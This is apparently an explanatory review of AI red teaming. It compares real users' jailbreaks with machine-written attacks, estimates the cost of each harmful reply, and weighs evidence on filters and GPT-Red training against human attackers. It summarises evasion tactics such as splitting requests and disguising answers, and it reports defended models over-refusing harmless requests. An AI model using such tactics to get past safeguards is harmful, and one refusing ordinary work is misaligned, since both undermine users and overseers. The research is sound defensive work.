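Conversation logs are a better guide to malicious users, because nobody paid the people in them or told them to attack. *WildTeaming at Scale* draws on two public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The researchers began with single-turn conversations that an automatic filter had flagged as harmful. They sent the users' messages to a model with light safety training and kept about 16,850 messages that drew a harmful reply.

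The researchers then read about 200 of these messages and identified 35 tactics. They gave the list to GPT-4, which searched all the messages for those tactics and new ones. It found about 105,000 uses of tactics, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 distinct kinds. Some users added a content warning, and others disguised the harm as a joke. The researchers also counted tactics in other collections:

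| Source of the attacks | Average number of tactics per prompt |
|---|---|
| Real users, WildChat | 6.93 |
| Real users, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 5.49 |
| TAP | 4.68 |
| PAIR | 4.64 |
| PAP | 3.93 |
| HH-RLHF, from conversations between crowdworkers and Anthropic's assistants | 1.77 |

By this count, the three automated methods came closer to real attackers than the crowdworkers did. But the researchers removed the real messages that failed against a safety-trained model, and they describe no such selection for the crowdworkers' messages. Anthropic's crowdworkers also mostly faced weakly protected assistants, which they could often provoke without much disguise. The crowdworkers could also spread their tactics over several turns, which a count per prompt may miss.

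WildTeaming builds new attacks by giving a language model a selection of these tactics to combine. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) points out that the selection is random and doesn't depend on which attacks worked before. A new attack may combine tactics that people have used separately but never together, so it isn't necessarily typical of real misuse.

### Simple attacks and copied ones

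Creo and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no difference in complexity between real conversations they classed as jailbreaks and ordinary ones, using measures such as length, vocabulary and predictability. Even the largest difference, in length, was small. A randomly chosen successful jailbreak would be longer than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation about 60% of the time.

The two studies selected different messages. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the assistant were toxic, whatever the user intended. This definition includes someone who swears at a chatbot until it swears back, but may miss someone who politely tricks it into explaining a crime, so some of the most elaborate attacks could be among the "ordinary" conversations. WildTeaming's selection favours elaborate attacks because simple ones tend to fail against a safety-trained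 model.

Whether machine-written attacks resemble human ones matters for claims that the machine-written ones succeed because they are complex. Diao and colleagues give their attacker model descriptions of imaginary people and have it write from each person's point of view. The hardest of these prompts succeeded between 44% and 84% of the time against eight models. Four sets of prompts that Diao and colleagues class as human red teaming succeeded less than 10% of the time. They think this is probably because those prompts are simpler.

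But they had filtered their own prompts for likely success and had their attacker model improve the weak ones, while the human sets stayed unchanged. Using imaginary people varies the supposed writer, but a real person in that position might not write such a message. If Creo and colleagues are right about typical abuse, making prompts more complex could make them more effective as attacks but less like what people write.

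Real attackers also copy from each other. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024. People uploaded attacks that anyone could reuse by adding a harmful request, and other users voted on whether the attacks worked. The site listed the most popular attacks first, which presumably encouraged people to use the same few. A realistic sample of misuse would therefore contain a lot of repetition. Removing near-duplicates helps a developer search for new weaknesses but makes the sample less representative of what malicious users send.

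### How far apart are people and machines?

People and attacker models sometimes use similar approaches. In the human red-teaming challenge described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), 51% of adversarial dialogues used impersonation or a fictional scenario. Tava's attacker model also came to rely on fiction and hypothetical cases, although the two categories aren't identical. Some participants in the human challenge succeeded simply by asking for what they wanted.

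What people write can depend as much on the occasion as on who they are. Creo and colleagues included data from red-teaming events at two successive DEF CON hacking conferences. The collections from these events differed more from each other than the specialist communities generally differed from the general public. A random conversation from one event would be longer than one from the other nearly three-quarters of the time. A single human collection is therefore a weak standard for judging whether a machine-written attack looks human.

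Many comparisons also leave out long conversations, which people often use when they can. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 224 Korean attacks that a model developer collected from its own annotators and an in-house event. Of these, 78% took place over several turns, with a median of six messages and a maximum of 78. WildTeaming's sample of real attacks contains only single-turn conversations, so it can't show whether malicious users also attack over several turns.

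No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how closely machine-written or crowdworkers' attacks resemble real misuse. The nearest evidence is *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), which compares how people and language models did a different task, rewriting truthful and deceptive statements. People shortened the statements by an average of 3.5 words, while the models lengthened them by 1.5. The models also raised a score for tone by 15.3 points, while people lowered it by about 1. Attacks that language models write on assistants may differ from people's in similar ways, and a defence trained on those attacks could learn to recognise the style instead of the harmful request.

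## What does one harmful reply cost?

A developer pays for attacks that fail as well as for attacks that work, and also for preparing them and checking the results. The cost of one harmful reply is therefore

(fixed cost + cost of attempts + cost of checking) / (number of distinct, confirmed harmful replies).

The divisor leaves out duplicates, and replies that turn out to be harmless on a second look.

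With crowdworkers, the fixed cost covers a chat interface, instructions and recruitment, and each attempt costs a few minutes' pay. An attacker model needs engineers, a judge and sometimes training, but each attempt can then cost a fraction of a cent. Somebody has to read each reply to check it, so the checking cost per reply is about the same for both methods, but an attacker model produces many more replies to read.

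### Crowdworkers

Workers on Mechanical Turk received $7.50 to $9.50 from Ganguli and colleagues for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 for each. By their own ratings they succeeded about 35% of the time, so one success cost between

$1.50 / 0.35 = $4.30 and $1.90 / 0.35 = $5.40.

Workers could finish at least two sets of five conversations in an hour, so they earned at least $15 to $19 an hour. California's minimum wage was $15 at the time. Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour, so at ten conversations an hour, each of their successes would have cost about $5.70.

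Ganguli and colleagues say the crowdworkers cost at least $60,000 in total. That is at least $1.54 for each of the 38,961 attacks and $4.40 per success, which agrees with the figures above.

The 35% success rate is an average over weak and strong targets, most of them weak. A conversation costs the same whatever the target, so if workers succeeded only 10% of the time, each success would cost $15 to $19.

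Workers also judge for themselves whether their attacks succeeded. If a reviewer earning $20 an hour takes three minutes to read each conversation, the review adds $1 to the cost of each claimed success. At the agreement Ganguli and colleagues measured (a kappa of 0.49), the reviewer would accept about 67% of the claims. The cost of a confirmed success would then rise to between $8 and $10. Duplicates, such as the attacks that workers made from templates, would raise it further, but nobody has measured by how much.

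The fixed costs were far larger than the workers' pay. According to Ganguli and colleagues, engineering and training and running the models raised the total at least tenfold. The total was therefore at least $600,000, or $44 per self-rated success. Some of this money paid for models that Anthropic also used in other research, so counting all of it overstates the cost of the attacks.

### An attacker model

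Perez and colleagues describe their computation but give no price, so the cost below is an estimate. It covers their zero-shot method, in which half a million questions produced 18,444 flagged replies.

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) that it reads or writes. Assume that the attacker model writes 20 tokens per question, and that the chatbot reads those 20 and writes 40 more. Both models have 280 billion parameters, so one question and its reply take

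2 × 280 billion × 80 = 45 trillion operations.

Generating half a million exchanges takes 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The model that judges the replies is 200 times smaller and adds less than 1% to that total. A rented processor that sustains 100 trillion operations a second would need about 62 hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would cost about $190, or one cent per flagged reply.

The estimate assumes that the software processes the chatbot's written introduction once and stores the result. If the introduction were 1,000 tokens long and the chatbot had to process it again for every question, the cost would rise to about 14 cents per flagged reply. The 7-billion-parameter attacker did about as well as the large one, but using a smaller attacker would save little because the chatbot accounts for three-quarters of the computation.

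Checking costs much more than computing. If a reviewer on $20 an hour needs 30 seconds for each short reply, all 18,444 take 154 hours and cost about $3,070. The result then depends on how many flags are correct. Under the two false-positive rates assumed earlier for this judge, the share was 74% or 20%:

| | 74% of flags correct | 20% of flags correct |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed harmful replies | 13,600 | 3,600 |
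| Cost of each | $0.24 | $0.90 |
| Cost of each distinct one, if one in ten is distinct | $2.40 | $9.00 |
| The same, if software removes duplicates before the review | $0.37 | $1.40 |

The figure of one in ten is only an illustration, but duplicates can erase most of the attacker model's price advantage. It is therefore better to remove them before paying people to read the replies, so that nobody is paid to read the same failure ten times.

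Even so, most of these figures are well below the $8 to $10 for a crowdworker's confirmed success, which isn't adjusted for duplicates. The costs aren't directly comparable, though, because the crowdworker figure is for a conversation of several turns in which the worker pursued a harm they chose, while the others are for a single offensive reply from a chatbot without safety training.

Fixed costs could again exceed the other costs. If setting up the experiment took $10,000 of an engineer's time, that would add between $0.73 and $2.80 to the cost of each confirmed reply. Training the judge also used 5,784 conversations between crowdworkers and chatbots. At Anthropic's rates, collecting them again would cost $8,700 to $11,000, not including labelling. Perez and colleagues could use an existing dataset, but a developer interested in a new kind of harm may have to pay for one.

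Reinforcement learning adds another fixed cost. Perez and colleagues spread the models over 128 TPU v3 machines (TPUs are Google's AI processors) but don't report how long training took. At an assumed $8 an hour for a machine with eight processor cores, one day would cost about $24,600. If "machine" means a single core, the unit they use when describing supervised learning, a day would cost about $3,100.

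Training the attacker raised the share of questions that drew a flagged reply from 3.7% to as much as 42.3%, which cuts the computing cost of a flagged reply from about 1 cent to 0.1 cents. Even at the lower price, one day of training would pay for itself only after more than 300,000 flagged replies, and most of those would be about being invisible. Training an attacker to save on computing therefore makes little sense against a chatbot this easy to provoke, but more sense when an untrained attacker hardly ever succeeds.

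### Experts

Experts work more slowly than crowdworkers and usually face harder targets. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red teamers attacked four defended models for Scale AI, which also sells red teaming. Each attacker had up to 30 minutes per goal. Successful attacks took an average of 12.6 to 17.3 minutes, depending on the model.

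Those averages leave out the failures. Against one model, CYGNET, the experts achieved about 70% of their goals and a success took 16.5 minutes. If one person tries each goal, and uses the full half-hour before giving up, the time per success is

(0.7 × 16.5 + 0.3 × 30) / 0.7 = 29 minutes.

This simplifies a procedure that allowed up to three attackers per goal. A second person started from scratch if the first had only partly succeeded, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. The 70% is therefore their combined success rate. If a second person had taken over every goal that the first one missed, each attacker would have needed to succeed only about 45% of the time, and the time per success would have been 53 minutes.

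At an assumed $100 an hour, 29 to 53 minutes of work costs $49 to $88. That rate is not excessive, since the budget in *Render Before Reading* works out at $139 an hour if its 144 hours were the seven testers' combined time. Review adds to the cost, because up to two people and a language model checked each attack.

A second experiment shows how far the time per successful attack can understate the work involved. The experts tried to recover knowledge about biology that a defence was supposed to have removed from a model. They had no technical training in biosecurity and found half an hour too short, so Li and colleagues lifted the time limit. The average successful attack took 20.5 minutes, only slightly longer than before, but the experts spent 240 hours on 43 questions. Their success rate was below the 70.4% they had reached against CYGNET, so they succeeded on at most 30 questions. Each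 success therefore took at least eight hours of work, or $800 at the same assumed rate.

Li and colleagues say that human red teaming is too expensive for most researchers outside industry. Judging by the sums above, this seems especially true of hard goals, where most of the money goes on failed attempts.

### When the target resists

Costs rise steeply as a target becomes safer. In the hacking puzzles that *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* analyses, 28.14% of messages succeeded on the easiest puzzle (about one in four) and 0.03% on the hardest (one in 3,300). If a person paid $20 an hour needs a minute for each message, a success costs $1.20 on the easiest puzzle and $1,100 on the hardest.

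The estimates for crowdworkers and the attacker model can be extended in the same way. The next table assumes $1.70 per crowdworker conversation and 17 cents for checking a flag. It also assumes a judge that catches every harmful reply and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

| True success rate | Crowdworkers' pay per success | Computing per success | Checking the judge's flags, per success |
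|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $17 | $0.004 | $0.18 |
| 1% | $170 | $0.04 | $0.33 |
| 0.1% | $1,700 | $0.37 | $1.80 |
| 0.01% | $17,000 | $3.70 | $17 |

At the lowest success rate, reviewers read about 100 harmless replies for every harmful one. At that rate, a better judge would save more money than a cheaper attacker model.

The table favors the attacker model because it assumes that the model's attacks succeed as often as crowdworkers' do. Simple questions about hobbies and superpowers might never succeed against a modern assistant. Successful attacks tend to be longer and cost more. *AMT-X* (2026), a system for automated attacks over several turns, cost 6.7 cents per attack in a run against six models. That is about 180 times the estimate for one of the 2022 questions, though still far below a crowdworker's $1.50. The attacker model accounted for only 31% of that cost, and the targets' replies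 for the rest.

Failed attacks usually cost more than successful ones because the attacker keeps going. In the same run, successful attacks took about 2.7 turns on average, while one failed attack lasted 15. *AIRTBench* (2025), a test of how well language models attack AI systems without human help, found a much wider gap. Successful runs typically cost between $0.002 and $6.06, and failed runs between $0.096 and $133.35. A developer who bases a budget on the cost of successful runs could therefore run out of money early.

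A stronger attacker model can be worth its higher price when a cheaper one can't solve the problem at all. In *AIRTBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate and cost $6.70 per run on average, compared with $0.13 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The cheaper model can make about 50 attempts for the same money, so it is hard to beat on problems that both can solve.

Query counts need the same correction for failures. *The Attacker Moves Second* gives the median number of queries that its automated search made before its first success, leaving out scenarios in which it had found nothing after 800. Adding the 800 queries spent on each failure gives a rough cost per success:

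| Target | Scenarios in which the search succeeded | Median queries, successes only | Queries per success, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 100% | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 75% | 58 | 325 |
| GPT-5 Mini with MELON | 71% | 110 | 437 |
| GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting | 47% | 73.5 | 976 |

(MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that still occur. The last column treats the medians as if they were averages.)

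When failed attacks are included, breaking spotlighting takes more than twice as many queries as breaking MELON, although MELON has the higher median. Both take far fewer queries than GCG, an older method that searches for strings of characters. GCG makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to produce one short string.

### Reusing what works

A developer can spread the cost of finding an attack over many targets. Two runs of *AutoRISE* (2026), an automated search for attack strategies, cost $115.85 and took about 15.4 hours in total. Testing the resulting attacks on another model cost $1 to $3. At $2 per test, the total is about $14 per model for ten models and just over $3 per model for a hundred. This low price is for static attacks, since the later models face attacks that the software developed against other models.

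Judging accounted for between 54% and 72% of the cost because three language models scored every reply. The cost estimate in *AMT-X* lists only the attacker and the targets. Published prices per attack can differ simply because some include judging and others don't.

Reliability costs extra too. Timm and colleagues estimate what an attacker would pay for a method that works repeatedly within a whole field, such as chemistry, and not just once. Their cost is

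price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate.

They point out that finding an attack that works once is easy, but proving that it works reliably takes many attempts. They therefore calculate how many attempts two kinds of attacker need. One gives every candidate the full test. The other first screens each candidate on a few requests, such as eight per field, and fully tests only those that pass. Suppose the full test takes 100 attempts and three of 50 candidates pass the screening. The first attacker makes 5,000 attempts and the second makes 700. Screening saves attempts, but a method that works only some of the time may fail it by chance.

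### Competitions and bounties

In a competition, the organisers award prizes for successful attacks and don't pay for failed attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes a competition with $20,000 in prizes. The best competitor overall received $8,000 and the seventh $250, and the shortest successful prompt on a challenge earned $200. The paper's counts of successful human attacks on individual defences add up to 635, so the organisers paid at most about $32 in prizes for each.

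That price looks low for attacks on defended models because most entrants were unpaid. If the roughly 500 competitors spent two hours each, the prize money would come to $20 an hour, about what Anthropic paid its freelancers, but only a few competitors won any. The organisers also had to build the platform and pay for the models. And many of the 635 attacks may be shortened versions of others, because shorter attacks earned more points.

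A bounty pays only for successful attacks, but the organisers still need to know how much effort each one took, because a defence that takes 100 hours to break is better than one that takes one hour. In the programme that *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes, participants reported their own development time with each submission. These reports are easy to collect, but people may misremember, and the reports leave out the time of anyone who gave up without submitting.

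### What the work does to people

Prices also exclude the effect on workers of reading disturbing material all day. Ganguli and colleagues thought reviewing might be riskier than attacking, because attackers could avoid subjects that upset them, while reviewers read conversations on subjects other people had chosen.

The researchers therefore assigned the reviewing only to Upwork freelancers, with whom they had a closer relationship. Reviewers could preview the harmful text and skip a conversation, and they shared a chat channel with one another and the research staff. The researchers also encouraged attackers to take breaks between sessions and to alternate with milder tasks. These measures take staff time and slow the work, so a low price per reply may mean a project left them out.

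Anthropic's well-being survey asked the reviewers how strongly the work had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). The negative emotions scored low, averaging 0.31 for upset, 0.24 each for ashamed, nervous and afraid, and 0.16 for hostile. The highest averages were 1.73 for attentive and 1.33 for active. Some reviewers commented that the tasks were fun and asked for more. Ganguli and colleagues report that the attackers also enjoyed their task, but give no figures for them.

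The results are encouraging, but they come from only 49 responses by 15 people, who could choose whether to answer. People who disliked the work may have stopped doing it, or may not have wanted to complain to the people paying them. The researchers sent the survey by hand through the shared channel, and responses came in irregularly, so the data provide little evidence about whether distress builds up over time. A low average is also compatible with a few bad experiences. A score of 0.31 over 49 responses is about 15 points in total, which could come from 15 responses reporting feeling slightly upset or four reporting feeling very upset.

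With an attacker model, people don't have to write the attacks, but they still have to read the results. In the estimate above, reviewers spend 154 hours reading offensive replies that they did not choose. Removing duplicates first would reduce that to about 15 hours.

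## Does training on machine-written attacks protect against people?

Developers can use machine-written attacks to train an assistant as well as to test it. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI argues that human red teaming produces useful examples but not the volume and variety of attacks that training needs. This is partly why the company built an attacker model. But an assistant trained this way must still withstand people, who may not attack it the way a language model does.

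### How attacks become training data

The most direct method pairs each attack with a safe reply. Suppose an attack presents a request for burglary instructions as a scene in a novel. A person or another model writes a reply that leaves out the instructions, and the developer trains the assistant to make that reply more probable. Training minimises

−log *p*(safe reply | attack),

averaged over all the attacks. To keep the assistant from refusing everything, developers also include harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a real novelist's question about plot, and pair them with helpful replies.

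Developers can also train on comparisons, as Ganguli and colleagues did when they built a preference model from workers' choices between two replies. The usual formula for this kind of training gives the model a penalty of

−log *σ*(*s*₁ − *s*₂), with *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)),

where *s*₁ is its score for the less harmful reply and *s*₂ its score for the more harmful one. If it scores them 1 and −1, the penalty is 0.13. If it has them the wrong way round, the penalty is 2.13. The developer can then use the scores to choose among an assistant's replies or to train it further.

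Another option is to leave the assistant as it is and train a filter to block harmful conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two such filters at Anthropic. One reads the user's message. The other reads the reply as the assistant writes it, estimates after each token whether the complete reply will be harmful, and stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold.

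The filter that reads replies has to learn from labels that apply to whole conversations. Two replies might open with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns to making a poison. Ordinary training would push the filter towards an estimate of 50% throughout that paragraph, because half the examples that contain it carry the label "harmful". *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the successor study, avoids this in one of its filters by giving the token at position *t* the weight

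exp(*z*ₜ / *τ*) / Σ exp(*z*ₛ / *τ*),

where *z* is the filter's smoothed score for harm, *τ* is a temperature that the researchers set to 1, and the sum runs over all positions *s*. For three tokens with scores of −3, −3 and 2, the weights are 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%. Training therefore concentrates on the part that looks harmful and mostly ignores the opening.

Developers can also train the attacker and defender together. OpenAI did this with GPT-Red, then used the finished attacker to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. The company keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so outsiders cannot use the skills GPT-Red learned.

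### Why the protection may not carry over

A defender may learn to recognise the attacker model instead of the harm. For example, most of the final attacks in one of Tava's experiments began with the same four words. A defender could stop all of those attacks by refusing any message that began that way, but that would not protect it against a person who began differently.

Training on single messages may also leave an assistant unprepared for attacks spread over a conversation. Li and colleagues at Scale AI point out that developers often train refusals on short, single-turn exchanges. A person can ask a series of questions that each look harmless but together amount to a harmful request, and an assistant that has learned to judge one message at a time may answer them all.

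People can also change tactics after the training has finished. Suppose every tactic works 40% of the time on an assistant. Training on machine-written attacks cuts this to 2% for the tactics that the attacker model used, and changes nothing else. If the developer tests the assistant with the same attacker model, 2% of the attacks succeed. If 70% of people's attempts use those same tactics, people succeed

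0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40% = 13.4%

of the time. Once they notice which tactics still work and use only those, their success rate returns to 40%. A test that replayed old human attacks would show the 13.4% and miss the 40%.

Some protection should carry over from machine-written attacks to human ones, because the harmful replies are the same whoever writes the attack. Instructions for making a poison, for example, have to appear in the reply whatever tactic the attacker used to get them. A filter that reads replies therefore has less need to anticipate tactics than an assistant that must recognise the attack itself. The filter's main weakness is a disguised reply, which looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the request.

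### Experts against four defences

The best-known evidence that resistance to machines can fail to mean resistance to people comes from the experiment by Li and colleagues, which produced a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks. They took 240 harmful goals from HarmBench, ranging from disinformation to chemical weapons, and used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the target. Four defences protected it in turn:

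- RR alters the model's internal activity when harmful content comes up, which often reduces the reply to gibberish.
- LAT trains the model while deliberately disturbing its internal activity, so that it behaves safely in spite of the disturbance.
- DERTA trains the model to refuse partway through a reply as well as at the start.
- CYGNET, a commercial system from Gray Swan, cuts off replies when it detects harmful content internally.

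At least six experienced red teamers attacked each defence. Most had tested three or more leading language models before their release. They worked through a chat window, each had up to half an hour per goal, and they could not see the model's internals.

Li and colleagues compared them with six automated attacks, all limited to a single turn. These included PAIR, the string-searching method GCG, and a version of the zero-shot method that Perez and colleagues had introduced in 2022. For the combined figure, a goal counted as achieved if any of the six attacks achieved it:

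| Share of goals achieved | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| Six automated attacks combined | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0% |
| Best single automated attack | 5.4% | 5.8% | 35.0% | 0% |
| Zero-shot method | 1.7% | 3.8% | 16.2% | not reported |

On the three open defences, the experts beat all the automated attacks combined by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. The 0% for CYGNET comes from its developers' paper. They may have given the model different instructions, so Li and colleagues advise against comparing that column directly.

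The automated results also poorly predicted which defence would work best against people. RR and LAT looked about equally safe under automated attack, but the experts' success rate was 24 percentage points higher against LAT than against RR. Defences differed in which tactics they stopped. One approach that red teamers relied on against CYGNET almost never worked against LAT, so they switched to others, which an automated attack with a fixed method cannot do.

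Judging errors are unlikely to explain the gap between human and automated attacks. Both kinds of attack counted as successful only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o agreed. GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the experts' attacks that the reviewers had accepted, so the success rates for human attacks may be slightly too low. It judged the automated attacks more leniently. People checked 100 replies to automated attacks that GPT-4o had labelled harmless and found no harmful ones.

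The number of turns probably explains much more. The experts took more than one turn in 91.62% of their successful attacks. If the other 8.38% were spread evenly across the defences, the experts achieved only about 4% of goals against RR in a single turn, 6% against LAT and 7% against DERTA, all below the combined automated result. They might have done better if they had been limited to one turn, because they would have written different messages. The experiment can't separate human skill from the benefit of conversation, and Li and colleagues suggest repeating it with people restricted to one turn or with automated attacks that use several.

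The human and automated attacks differed in other ways. The experts could choose among three settings for how random the replies were, and could send as many messages as they wanted in their half-hour. Two of the automated attacks had access to the model's internals, which the experts did not. Human attacks also cost orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost might look different. The experts had no particular incentive to go easy on the target, but a real attacker who wanted only one piece of information could spend days trying to get it.

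Li and colleagues left out any defence that its developers had optimised against a particular attack, because such a defence might do well against that attack alone. This is the most important limitation here, because it means their experiment doesn't test the effect of training a model on machine-written attacks. It does show that a model can pass a battery of automated tests and still fail against people. A developer who trains a model on machine-written attacks and measures progress with the same kind of attack could therefore overestimate how well the model resists people.

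The researchers saw a similar gap in their experiment on removed biology knowledge, which the experts recovered 25.6 percentage points more often than the six automated attacks combined. The conditions were again unequal, because the experts had no time limit.

Several of the experts also complained in a survey that the defended models refused harmless requests. One wrote that the models were all "TOO safe" and that users would look for an alternative. A fair test of any training method has to measure these refusals too, because a model could resist every attacker simply by refusing every request.

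### Paid red teamers against Anthropic's filters

The strongest evidence that protection can carry over to attacks by people comes from Anthropic's filters. Sharma and colleagues began with a written list of rules, which they call a constitution, for what content is permitted and forbidden. The rules in their main test covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For example, they permit explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify a restricted chemical.

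A language model without safety training then wrote requests and replies for each category. Software produced more examples by paraphrasing and translating these and applying known attack techniques to them. The researchers also gave a language model descriptions of known techniques and had it write new attacks, including long and multi-turn ones. They credit this idea to Perez and colleagues (2022). The filters therefore learned mainly from machine-written text.

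Anthropic then offered people bounties to break them. Through HackerOne, which runs programmes for finding security flaws, it received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including academics, experienced red teamers and motivated newcomers. About 183 took an active part, which the researchers define as sending at least 15 messages and being blocked at least three times. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Each answer again had to score at least half as many marks as an unprotected model's answer. The maximum bounty was $15,000, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

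Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. If the active participants did nearly all of the work, they spent about 26 hours each. Participants submitted 113 reports, of which nine answered more than six of the ten questions and none answered all ten. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

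The researchers set the threshold at all ten questions because a complicated weapon takes many steps. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on the most successful participant. Over ten independent steps, the attacker would get all ten answers only 0.6% of the time. A real attacker could retry or look elsewhere for the missing steps, so this figure illustrates the reasoning but isn't a reliable estimate of the risk.

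Many of the partial successes may have been worth less than they seem, because the best reports mostly reworded the questions to sound innocent or drew out very long answers that gained marks through length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that participants had found the weakest part of the system, the marking scheme. One report appeared to answer every question, but it relied on a fault that training on attacks cannot repair, in which up to 128 more tokens got through after the filter had detected harm.

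The researchers also replayed a random 10% of the participants' messages against different versions of the system. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, 14% against the ordinary assistant, 2% with the filter on incoming messages, and 0.5% with both filters. Most attempts would therefore have failed even against an unprotected model, often because participants had changed the question too much while trying to get it past the filters. The two filters stopped about 96% of the messages that would have worked on the ordinary assistant.

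These filters were too strict for normal use, however, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude service. Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and stopped over 95% of a new set of attacks. But the researchers assembled those attacks themselves by combining known techniques, so the result doesn't show how the practical version would perform against human attackers.

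### When the filters became less strict

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a better idea, because its four systems all refused less than 0.1% of ordinary traffic. Red teamers now had to answer eight questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk breach if it answered more than five of them, and as universal if it answered all eight:

| System | Attempts | High-risk breaches | Breaches per million attempts | Universal breaches |
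|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The previous generation used the same design as the 2025 prototype, with separate filters for messages and replies. Participants reported that its universal breaches took an average of 27 hours to find. That is about as long as the average active participant had spent on the prototype, which nobody broke completely. The prototype's strictness probably accounts for much of the difference.

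Participants got past the previous generation with attacks that split a harmful request into pieces or had the assistant disguise its answer. The researchers responded with an exchange filter, which reads each reply together with the message that prompted it and so can often recognise a disguised answer. They reused the existing filter for incoming messages in this role, without any special training. The improvement in the table's second row therefore came from a better design and doesn't show that better training data helped.

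Evading a filter can also make the assistant's answers worse. The researchers applied two such attacks to a set of difficult science questions. The assistant's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive unreliable instructions, although the damage seems to vary between attacks.

The production version faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attack and had one high-risk breach, which took 30 hours to find. It has the lowest breach rate, but one breach is weak evidence. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, and there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The production version is probably stronger than the previous generation, but the figures aren't enough to conclude that it is stronger than the two-stage filter.

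No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage filter either. Outside experts did, with considerable effort and the help of automated tools. The programme's result therefore reflects who took part as well as how strong the filter is. Some participants probably used software too, since they made 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, or almost two a minute.

The two studies show that filters trained largely on machine-written material can withstand paid, adaptive human attackers for a long time. They don't show that machine-written attacks are better training material than human ones, because neither study included attacks on a filter trained only on human attacks. The machine-written attacks drew on human knowledge, since the language model received descriptions of techniques that people had found or published. Human attacks may also have entered the training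 data directly. The researchers tested some of the later filters on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, all from red teamers whose exchanges had never entered the training data, which implies that other red teamers' exchanges had.

The result may not extend to other harms. Anthropic could write fairly precise rules about weapons and then block a narrow range of answers with little effect on ordinary users. A filter for insults or bad advice would have to make finer distinctions in a much larger share of conversations.

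### GPT-5.6 and GPT-Red's attacks

OpenAI trained the assistant itself on machine-written attacks. In July 2026 it released GPT-5.6, whose most capable version is called Sol. OpenAI reports that Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules. One kind of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and works less than 10% of the time on Sol.

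The 0.05% success rate per attempt against Sol covers only direct attacks, not instructions hidden in material that the model reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for these indirect attacks by GPT-Red, which succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The rate for Sol is about 75 times its rate for direct attacks. In 20 independent attempts against Sol, the chance of at least one success would be about 1% for direct attacks and 54% for indirect ones. Repeated attempts on the same task are not fully independent, so the true figures would differ.

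OpenAI also tested whether the training had made the model less capable or more likely to refuse legitimate requests, and found no such effect. But OpenAI compares successive releases, which differ in more than their training on attacks. Comparing two copies of GPT-5.6, one trained with GPT-Red's attacks and one without, would show more clearly how much GPT-Red contributed.

Testing Sol against GPT-Red shows that Sol learned to resist the attacker it had trained against, but not how well it resists people. The announcement gives no success rate for human attackers against GPT-5.6, and its comparison between GPT-Red and people used the older GPT-5.1. The public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe took place in 2025, before GPT-5.6 existed. OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), gives prompt-injection results for GPT-Red and for a collection of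 known attacks, but not for people attacking the model live.

The known attacks come from a different source, so they provide a limited check. On those that arrive through connected apps, Sol scored a perfect 1.000, compared with 0.649 for its predecessor, GPT-5.1. On stronger ones that arrive through search results and function calls, Sol scored 0.910, compared with 0.423. It resists these attacks less well than it resists GPT-Red's direct ones. The known attacks are also static, so a person who could revise them might do better.

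The system card also has evidence about jailbreaks, which try to make the model give forbidden help. One test uses multi-turn attacks that OpenAI derived from its internal red-teaming exercises and that adapt during the conversation. The test runs without external filters, so it measures the model alone. Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, so the large gain against prompt injections apparently did not extend to these attacks. That is not very surprising, because GPT-Red's training concentrated on prompt injection. OpenAI also cautions that the test is still under development.

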